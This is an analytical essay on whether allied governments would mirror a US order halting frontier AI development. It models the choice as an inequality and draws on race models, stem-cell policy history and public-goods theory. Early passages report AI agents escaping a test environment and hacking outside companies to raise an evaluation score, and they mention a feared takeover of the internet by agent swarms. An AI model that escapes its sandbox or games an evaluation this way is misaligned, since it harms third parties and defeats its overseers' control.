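# Why allies might refuse to mirror an AI halt order

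## What an ally is asked to do when another country halts AI development

A halt order is a government's binding instruction to AI developers to stop training, running or releasing specified systems for a time. It could cover every model above a certain size or just one company's newest, and it could last three weeks or until a new agency finishes writing its rules. The halting state is the first country to issue such an order. This would most likely be the United States, because most frontier developers (the companies and laboratories whose models are among the most capable) are American.

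An American order binds the people and companies that American law can reach. A French company that trains a model in a French data centre is mostly beyond that reach, and only the authorities that govern it at home can order it to stop. If France wants the work to stop too, it has to mirror the American order by issuing a matching one under its own law. A government asked to mirror an order decides for itself whether to do so, and if it agrees, it must find its own legal basis and answer to its own parliament and courts for the result. Enforcing the American order would instead mean carrying out a foreign decision as it stood.

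The question became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. Governments are in much the same position, except that a government can bind every company on its territory at once.

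### Orders, powers and bills up to December 2026

No government is known to have ordered its developers to stop training their most capable systems. The closest case, in the United States, concerned access to models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because officials judged that its capabilities were similar. Anthropic's suspension applied to everyone, so customers in allied countries lost the models without their governments having to decide anything. An American order can switch off an American model worldwide, but it can't stop a company abroad from training a replacement, so an ally would be asked to stop that company with an order of its own.

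Apart from export law, American legal powers over AI looked weak. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) pointed out that the order on AI and cybersecurity President Trump signed in June does not even compel companies to share information about their latest models. The administration is doing more than the order's text suggests, however. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls its framework for frontier models a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, and the unknowns Conner lists include which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That last point should matter a lot to an ally, because a government that cannot examine a model has to rely on the halting state's account of how dangerous it is.

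On 29 September the White House issued two documents, neither of which provides for a halt. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the first, an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies are to use "super intelligence" in their communications instead, and officials have 60 days to propose a federal definition for Congress to enact.

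The other document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that bears the signatures of Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As the law firm Crowell & Moring sets it out in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems
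- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. The accord leaves open who will do the audits and how they will test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. An ally that wanted to follow the American example of 29 September could mirror only a change of terminology and a voluntary audit.

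So far, the power to halt exists only in bills. The closest match to a halt order as defined above is in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model, on a finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use matters because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, which a ban on release alone would not stop.

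The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, after which the department could order a slowdown or a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, so it might well not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

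Two further bills come from the left of the Democratic Party. The fullest description of them is a hostile column, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), so the details should be treated with some caution. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would freeze all training and modification of systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules in place. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres and ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The export ban is in effect a demand that other countries mirror the law, with the loss of US hardware as the penalty for refusing.

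In early December 2026 none of these had become law. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, which makes some kind of legislation more likely, but the president prefers voluntary commitments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other. Allies' laws vary, and where governments have powers, these tend to cover models on the market more than models in development. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

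### What the pacing proposals asked for

The proposals that set off most of the debate in 2026 asked for less than a halt. In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a little later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out.

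So the signatories wanted a working way to slow AI development but left open when anyone should use it. They argued that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the tools to slow down together do not exist yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the laboratories design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

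Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents, which pursue ends nobody gave them, will do. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps. The first, Embedded Evaluators, gives outside inspectors the same access as employees. Under the second, Democratic Coordination, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, Global Coordination, democratic governments try to bring in authoritarian ones.

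Democratic Coordination is the step that involves allies. Amodei addresses it first to companies, and asks governments to support forms of coordination that would otherwise be legally difficult. Plaintiffs in the United States have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring. Amodei also promises that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", which may be less reassuring to allies such as France and South Korea.

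For the global step, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop improved versions of themselves, would be the hardest. Amodei compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

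Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The paper outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

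An ally asked to match a speed limit on AI development would face the same kind of choice as one asked to match a halt. Its companies would give up less by complying, but its compliance would also remove less risk. Allies might therefore be reluctant to adopt the laboratories' proposals too.

### Where allies stand

Allies differ in how much AI development they have to stop. The table sorts them by position, with a few examples for each.

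| Position | Examples | What a matching order would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers of their own | France (Mistral AI), Canada (Cohere) | Training and sales by domestic companies, often ones the government has courted |
| Hosts of foreign-owned laboratories or data centres | United Kingdom (Google DeepMind), Ireland and Norway (data centres) | Work that the foreign parent may have stopped already, and any computing that other customers rent there |
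| Suppliers of chips and chip tools | Netherlands (ASML), Japan (Tokyo Electron), South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), Taiwan (TSMC) | Little directly, though orders for chips and machines could fall |
| Customers | Portugal, New Zealand and many others | Almost nothing at home beyond the use of foreign models |

The categories overlap. Japan and South Korea supply the chip industry and also have companies that train large models, and Britain is a host with its own AI start-ups. Taiwan has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but it belongs on any list of partners that matter to AI. "Frontier" overstates the position of Mistral and Cohere, which trail the leading American laboratories, though the gap would narrow if the Americans had to halt for a few months.

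An ally's share of the world's compute is a rough measure of how much AI activity it could stop. Compute is the processing power that AI training and use require, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found about 75% of the performance in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. The data date from March 2025 and cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so they support only order-of-magnitude comparisons. The figures also go by location, and American companies own some of the compute in allied countries. An American order to those companies might idle it without the host country's help.

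### The mirroring condition

The reasons for and against mirroring fit into one inequality. An ally mirrors when

p × d × L + R > G + K

The left side is what the ally gets from halting and the right side is what halting costs it.

- p is the chance of catastrophe that the ally sees if development continues. It is the ally's own estimate, which may be far from the halting state's.
- d is the share of that risk that the ally's own halt removes, over and above whatever the halting state has achieved by stopping first.
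- L is the ally's loss if the catastrophe happens. Harm to other countries counts only so far as the ally cares about it.
- R is what others grant the ally for mirroring or withhold from it for refusing, such as access to chips, money or a promise to halt in return.
- G is what its firms gain from carrying on while their competitors cannot.
- K is the legal and political cost of issuing the order.

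Suppose an invented ally, a mid-sized European country with some AI companies of its own, puts p at 2% and d at 5%. It values L at €10,000bn, roughly two years of Germany's economic output. Its firms stand to gain €15bn (G), the legal and political cost is €5bn (K), and nobody has offered or threatened anything, so R is zero. The benefit of mirroring is 0.02 × 0.05 × €10,000bn = €10bn, and the cost is €15bn + €5bn = €20bn, so the ally refuses.

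This ally estimates that continued development carries an expected loss of €200bn (2% of €10,000bn), ten times what a halt would cost it. It still refuses to halt because doing so would remove only a twentieth of that loss, or €10bn. It would agree if p, d or L more than doubled, if R exceeded €10bn, or if G and K together fell below €10bn.

All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or d for any country, and reasonable people disagree about p by factors of a hundred. L is hardly more certain. Anyone who takes the catastrophe to be human extinction will choose a value so large that it outweighs everything on the right-hand side, unless p or d is tiny. The condition is useful for locating a disagreement, because two people who argue about whether an ally would follow a halt may agree on the danger and differ only about d, or about R. It can't be used to predict what a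 real government will do.

Governments also don't calculate this way, because they are coalitions of ministries and parties. An economics ministry that has spent years nurturing a national AI company will see G clearly, the security services will worry about p and about what Washington might withhold, and the justice ministry will want to know which statute the order rests on. A junior coalition partner may threaten to leave the government over any of these concerns. No one adds up the terms, and the outcome can depend on which minister has the most influence with the prime minister that week.

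## What an ally's AI firms gain if they carry on

In the mirroring condition, G is what an ally's firms gain if their country lets them carry on instead of mirroring the halt, which was €15bn for the invented ally. It therefore includes both the ordinary business that a matching order would have interrupted and the extra business they get because the Americans have stopped.

Some of that extra business is backfill, meaning sales or work that the ally's firms take over from firms the halt has stopped. Backfill often, but not always, comes with leakage, which is the share of the halted activity that reappears in countries that did not halt. If a French company sells more of its existing model while American firms are barred from training new ones, it gains backfill without leakage, because no halted training has reappeared in another country. A training run that moves to a rented data centre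 in Norway is leakage, though Norway may earn only the rent.

### How business moves

Customers are likely to move first, and how fast they move depends on what the order stops. If American models have to be switched off, every business that has built on them needs a substitute within days. If the order covers only training, existing models keep working, and customers have little reason to leave until a foreign rival offers a better one.

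Switching models seems easy. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, and its chief executive said that this halved costs and improved performance, according to DCNews. If American firms halted, some of their customers would presumably switch to Chinese models too, rather than to Mistral's.

An ally's AI firms also stand to gain researchers and investors. Few people would move their family from San Francisco to Paris because of a three-week pause, but more might if the order had no end date. Money can move faster than people. A halt would leave capital raised for an American training run idle, and a European laboratory still allowed to train models could use it.

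Allied firms could also gain access to more compute. An American order would still apply to an American laboratory renting machines in Norway, but a company outside American jurisdiction could rent the same machines. A halt would also leave many American data centres without their largest tenants. Unless the order forbade it, their owners would have good reason to offer the space to foreign laboratories at a discount, which could speed up the laboratories trailing the American ones.

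### Catching up during a halt

Finally, the ally's firms could narrow their technical gap with American firms. Suppose the ally's best laboratory is eight months behind the American leader and the Americans halt for six months. If the ally's laboratory keeps advancing at the leader's normal pace, it ends the halt two months behind. At half that pace, it ends five months behind. In general, the remaining gap is g − v × h, where g is the initial gap, h is the length of the halt and v is the speed of the ally's laboratory as a fraction of the leader's normal speed.

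There are decent arguments for expecting either slow or fast progress from an ally's firms during a halt. Followers learn from what leaders publish and release, so they may slow down when the leader stops doing both, and they usually have less compute. But a follower eight months behind is working on problems that the leader has already solved, and it may be hiring people from the halted laboratories.

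Suppose each month of the halt brings the ally's firms €1bn in profit from customers who switch, and each month of the gap they close is worth another €1.5bn in later sales. If the firms work at full speed through a six-month halt, they close six months of the gap, and G is 6 × €1bn + 6 × €1.5bn = €15bn, as in the baseline example.

| Length of halt | Gap left at full speed | Gap left at half speed | G at full speed | G at half speed |
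|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months | 7.5 months | €2.5bn | €1.75bn |
| 3 months | 5 months | 6.5 months | €7.5bn | €5.25bn |
| 6 months | 2 months | 5 months | €15bn | €10.5bn |
| 12 months | ally leads by 4 months | 2 months | €30bn | €21bn |

The straight-line growth is a simplification. Customers would probably wait out a halt of a few weeks, so the true gain from a very short one may be close to nothing. A year-long halt could be worth more than the table shows, because by continuing at full speed the ally's firm would end up with the best model, and many customers won't pay much for the second best.

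Asking an ally for a shorter halt makes mirroring easier only when most of the benefit comes early, as it might with a pause to close a particular security hole. In the baseline example, the benefit of mirroring was €10bn and the legal and political cost was €5bn. If the benefit stays at €10bn however short the halt is, the ally mirrors when G is below €5bn, which means a halt of less than two months at full speed or just under three at half speed. But if a shorter halt removes proportionally less danger, the benefit is only about €1.7bn per month of halt. G adds more than that per month at either speed, so the ally refuses at every length.

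### What the race models add

Researchers have used formal models of technology races to study how competition affects the risks that developers take. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

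A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The model's Nash equilibrium is the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When nobody knows any team's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the expected loss balance when s = µ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

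The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk in every column. At higher values of µ, however, extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Ignorance is safest throughout, which the paper calls surprising. At lower enmity, though, full openness is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

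Enmity (e) is the part of the model that applies most easily to allies. France would rather Mistral won, but it would hardly regard an American success as a catastrophe. The relevant rows are therefore those with e = 0.5 or less, where allies are safer if they show each other their AI capabilities.

The result on close races also applies here. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, as long as the lead is smaller than e. In the catch-up example, the follower cuts the lead from eight months to two. If the model's lead can be measured in months of progress, the leader's safety level could fall to a quarter of what it was before the halt. An unmirrored halt might therefore make the race more dangerous than it was before.

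Other parts of the model don't apply here. In the model, no team can stop and only one can win, whereas an ally's firms could make €15bn from a halt without coming first. The model explains why competitors cut corners, but it is little use for estimating the size of G.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes some of these assumptions by making the competitors states and letting luck affect who wins. Its key parameter is decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which the better performer always wins. In less decisive races, cutting corners gains a state little, so states mostly don't do it. Public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high, so the earlier warning about openness applies much more narrowly.

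Emery-Xu and colleagues also presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. In an extension of their model, the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well. Both sides then take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This extension fits an ally whose firms keep testing models during another country's halt.

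Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that learn over time and choose when to deploy a technology. In this model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Most allies are laggards of this kind, but a halt gives them months to catch up.

Two papers from 2026 include profits, and so come closer to G. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In the "pacing" equilibrium, the leader may pause, but the follower races until it catches up. The follower has no reason to wait, because it profits from catching up and adds nothing to the danger while it is behind. An ally eight months behind at the start of a six-month halt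 would be in the follower's position throughout. The model leaves out the possibility that a follower is more careless than the leader, in which case its weaker AI systems could also be dangerous.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats stopping as permanent and finds that the last firm still developing will continue as long as further development raises its profits at a faster rate than disaster threatens them. If another year of work would raise all its future profits by 20%, the firm tolerates a disaster rate of up to about 20% a year. This tolerance is alarmingly high because the paper assumes that the firm loses only its own profits in a disaster. A government also loses its citizens, so it should stop far sooner, but a ministry that takes its estimate of G from the national AI company may also adopt some of the company's tolerance for risk.

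In the same model, when the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. An American halt would stop the American rivals of an ally's firms, so some allies may not need persuading.

Fear of falling behind could matter as much as profit. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate pay, but it built up a private risk of at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Based on the experiment and an accompanying model, the paper attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not to appetite for risk alone. A game is weak evidence of how cabinets would behave, but if the finding carries over, a halt should calm the followers while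 it lasts, and they should become nervous again as the restart approaches.

### What happened when the United States restricted stem-cell research

Human embryonic stem-cell research provides useful evidence from outside the models. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush barred federal funding for work on cell lines extracted after that date and allowed only limited funding for work on some of the earlier ones. The research itself stayed legal, and other countries were free to carry on.

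In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tried to measure the effect. They started with core stem-cell papers published before the decision, taken from a National Institutes of Health report, and traced all the later papers that cited them. To estimate what American scientists would have done without the policy, they mainly used citations to the founding papers on RNA interference, a breakthrough of about the same age that the policy didn't affect. They then compared how the American share of follow-on work changed in the two fields, a method known as difference-in-differences. Anything that affected American biology as a whole, such as the spread of science to other countries, should show up in both fields and cancel out.

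Furman and colleagues estimate that American output fell 35–40% short of what it would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities made up nearly all the lost ground, which Furman and colleagues attribute to new sources of funding. Work with foreign partners suffered less than purely American work.

In a later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) are more sceptical that the policy did any lasting harm. They counted publications instead of citations to core papers and followed them to 2010. The American share of embryonic stem-cell papers was 34%, the same as for papers on RNA interference. They too found an early lag, so the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, but the lag didn't last.

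By the same counts, countries with permissive rules gained. They wrote 54% of the papers on embryonic stem cells and 37% of those on RNA interference, the comparison field. Israel and Singapore each wrote 4% of the stem-cell papers and 1% of the RNA interference papers, and South Korea wrote 5% and 2%. Germany and Japan, which had restrictive rules of their own, had smaller shares in stem cells than in RNA interference, with 4% against 7% for Germany and 4% against 10% for Japan. Both countries adopted those rules for domestic ethical reasons, not under American pressure, but a government asked to mirror a restriction would worry about roughly this kind of loss.

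Some countries saw an opportunity in stem-cell research. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews from China, India and Brazil in which people called the field strategic because the United States and others were holding back. Almost 30% of American scientists' embryonic stem-cell publications had a co-author in another country. These scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, against 1.5 times in the comparison fields.

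So leakage happened quickly, and small countries with some existing strength gained most from it. The comparison with AI is loose, and a halt order could cause more leakage or less. The 2001 policy withdrew one source of money, which American states and private donors partly replaced, while a halt order would leave companies at home no such way round it, which suggests more leakage. But a frontier training run costs much more than a stem-cell laboratory and could move to far fewer places, which suggests less. The stem-cell evidence also covers shares of papers, not profits, so it can't be used to put a figure on G.

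### What Europe had at stake in late 2026

European governments had a growing stake in AI. In early November 2026, Germany presented a plan to become a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and to help establish at least three European frontier laboratories by then, according to DCNews. On 13 November, European Union leaders met in Dublin for their first AI summit. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI, briefed them. Competitiveness came first on the agenda, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

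Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said afterwards that "tech sovereignty" would take at least €500bn of investment. She also said that the Commission was mobilising around €30bn for seven "AI gigafactories", or very large AI data centres, The Brussels Times reported. The leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027. Stanciuc says a dispute among member states over the next EU budget is holding up the gigafactory plan.

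These sums are what Europe might spend over years, partly on things other than AI. They are not estimates of G, and nobody knows what the spending would earn. But they do show why a halt would be politically difficult. A chancellor who has just promised three new frontier laboratories will find it hard to order the existing ones to stop, and an idle gigafactory would embarrass everyone who paid for it.

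Mistral has the most to gain. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that Europe has the talent but suffers from a "balance sheet problem", meaning a lack of capital and of compute for training advanced models. A halt in the United States would ease that problem if investors and spare compute moved to Mistral. Mistral's largest market is manufacturing, where it works with Airbus and with ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, so the customers it would most plausibly gain are industrial companies that had been using American models.

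### Reasons to think the gain is smaller

Many Europeans doubt that the continent needs frontier models. In September 2026 EU leaders favoured building applications on foreign models, according to DCNews. On this view the money is in applying AI to Europe's industrial data and expertise, and the Americans and Chinese can pay for the models. Mensch calls this a "fundamental error" in a column that ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises. He argues that the internet ran on open protocols that nobody owned, but the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or cut off access, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable and Mythos in June.

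Which side is right depends on what the halt covers. If only training stops and American models keep running, companies that build applications lose little, and a government that relies on them gives up little by mirroring the order. Mensch's argument has force if the order switches the models off. Those companies would then be in trouble whether or not their government mirrored it, but refusing would at least keep any European substitutes available.

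Cost is another reason to doubt the gains. ITPro reports an estimate by CCIA Europe, a trade body, that sovereign AI could cost the EU €115bn over ten years, more than six times the bloc's own upper estimate of €18bn. CCIA Europe's members are mostly American companies that stand to lose sales, so the figure deserves some suspicion. It is still plausible that the cost would exceed the EU's estimate, and any money spent on catching up must be subtracted from what catching up earns. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the upside of national races may be overestimated, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race too.

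European laboratories train on American chips and also need chips to serve new customers, so a shortage would limit both catch-up and backfill. In the baseline example, a follower that couldn't advance at all would still gain €6bn over six months from customers who switched to it. Carrying on would also avoid the €5bn legal and political cost of mirroring, for a total of €11bn, only €1bn more than the benefit of mirroring. If a fifth of those customers instead chose a Chinese supplier, as Ecosia did, G would fall to €4.8bn and the ally would mirror.

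## Free-riding on another country's halt

An ally may refuse to mirror a halt even if its firms gain nothing from carrying on, because it can free-ride, enjoying the safety that another country's halt provides without the burden of halting. Portugal and New Zealand, for example, have no frontier developers, so they would gain almost nothing from carrying on. But if an American halt makes an AI catastrophe less likely, they are safer too, and nobody can charge them for it.

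Free-riding enters the mirroring condition through d, the share of the risk that the ally's own halt removes. For the invented ally, d was 5% and the expected loss was €200bn. If that ally had almost no AI industry, so that G was zero and d was 0.1%, its order would save it €0.2bn. With few companies to object, the legal and political cost (K) might fall from €5bn to €1bn, but the ally would still refuse because K would exceed the saving.

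A country can also gain competitively from another's halt without free-riding. A government that thinks AI is harmless sees no safety benefit to free-ride on, but its firms can still take customers from halted American firms. The two problems also need different remedies, because depriving an ally's firms of their extra sales would not persuade a free-riding country that has no such firms.

### How several countries' halts combine

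Economists call this kind of safety a public good: countries that don't pay for it still enjoy it, and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. How much a single country's contribution matters depends on how the contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules:

- Sum: the total is all the contributions added together, as with cuts in carbon emissions.
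- Weakest link: the total equals the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall that protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch.
- Best shot: the total equals the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

Hirshleifer showed that contributors give less than the ideal amount under the sum rule, and that the shortfall is much smaller under weakest link and larger under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly supported these predictions. The players took turns contributing, as countries would if the United States halted first and its allies then decided whether to follow.

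The sum rule applies to a halt if risk falls in proportion to the compute that stops. The invented ally's 5% is then its share of the world's compute, and the benefit of mirroring is €10bn. A 5% share is a generous assumption for one mid-sized country, since it is about half the combined share of all countries other than the United States and China in the data from Pilz and colleagues. The American share is about 75%, so an American halt would spare the ally €150bn of its expected loss even if the ally did nothing.

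The weakest-link rule applies if any one remaining project can cause the whole catastrophe. Amodei's fear that a single swarm of agents could take over the internet roughly fits this case. As long as someone else carries on, the ally's halt removes almost none of the danger, so d and the benefit are both near zero. But if the ally runs the last remaining project, d is near 100% and halting is worth about €200bn, so it halts.

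The weakest-link rule applies only if the projects share a danger. It isn't enough that any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Suppose 20 equal projects each have a separate 0.1% chance of disaster, or about 2% in total. Stopping one project removes about a twentieth of the original risk, whether or not the other 19 are still running, so the sum rule still applies. An example of a shared danger is a 2% chance that nobody can control AI systems beyond a certain level of capability. In that case, if one project would end in disaster, so would the others.

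The rule that fits better depends on the type of catastrophe. Accidents and criminal misuse probably become more frequent as more systems run, which suggests the sum rule. Loss of control over a very capable system looks more like a weakest-link problem, because laboratories use similar methods and are likely to miss the same dangers. A government that orders a halt is more likely to be worried about loss of control, but its allies may be worried about hackers.

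The best-shot model fits safety research better than it fits halting. If one laboratory works out how to control advanced systems and publishes the method, everyone can use it. The University of Warwick's *Burden Sharing in Alliances* gives a two-country example with the same structure. Either country can protect the whole region at a cost C, and each gains B from the protection. If B is less than C but more than half of it, neither will act alone, although both would gain by splitting the cost. An ally might leave the research to the Americans for the same reason, or insist that its own laboratories must continue because they might find the method.

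The value of d can also change during a halt. If a follower adds no danger until it catches up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, its government could fairly say that a matching order can wait. Leakage can also change d for countries with no AI projects. Their orders would stop nothing at first, but once enough other countries have halted, a developer may move to one that hasn't.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

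Suppose the United States and China have halted, and only five allies, each identical to the invented one, still have projects running. Halting costs each ally €20bn. Under the sum rule, every halt is worth €10bn to each of the five. Under the weakest-link rule, no ally benefits until all five have halted, and then each gains €200bn. The table gives one ally's result in billions of euros, compared with none of the five halting.

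| Other allies that halt | Sum: it halts | Sum: it refuses | Weakest link: it halts | Weakest link: it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | −20 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 180 | 0 |

Under the sum rule, the ally is €10bn better off refusing, whatever the others do. All five therefore refuse and gain nothing, although each would have gained €30bn if they had all halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the AI labs.

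Under the weakest-link rule, an ally does best by halting if all the others halt and by carrying on if any of them carries on. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Every country prefers that all halt, but one that halts while another carries on pays €20bn and gains nothing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an ally gains by refusing to halt whatever the others do, so showing it that they have halted won't persuade it to join them. The halting state has to change the payoffs, with a reward or penalty worth more than €10bn to each ally. Individuals solve such problems with contracts that courts enforce. No court can enforce an agreement against a state in the same way, so the agreement itself has to give each state a reason to comply.

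In an assurance game, an ally mainly needs confidence that the others will halt. It should halt if it sees more than a 10% chance (€20bn ÷ €200bn) that all four others will. If their decisions are independent, each of them must be at least 56% likely to halt. With ten others, the figure is 79%. Halting first and letting inspectors in could therefore be more effective than offering money. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) offers some theoretical support, because self-enforcing arrangements in its model improve on the usual outcome for "weaker-link" goods, a softer version of the weakest link.

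An ally may struggle to be confident that others will halt. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute says a slowdown would need substantial cooperation between companies and governments across countries, which she calls "highly unrealistic" in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* (2026). If China were still deciding and the ally gave it only a 5% chance of halting, the ally would refuse even if it were certain that everyone else would halt. A single sceptical ally could also undo the effort. If the last of the five put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 2%, halting would be worth only €10bn to it, so it would carry on and the other four would have halted for nothing.

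### Free-riding in NATO

Economists have studied free-riding between allies mostly through defence budgets. Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) describes two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face a common enemy and pay the same price for defence. Alone, each country buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. Big Atlantis values defence more, so it buys more. Once they are allies, each is also protected by the other's forces. Little Atlantis now has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none. In a more realistic version, Little Atlantis puts some of its savings back into defence, but it still pays less than its share.

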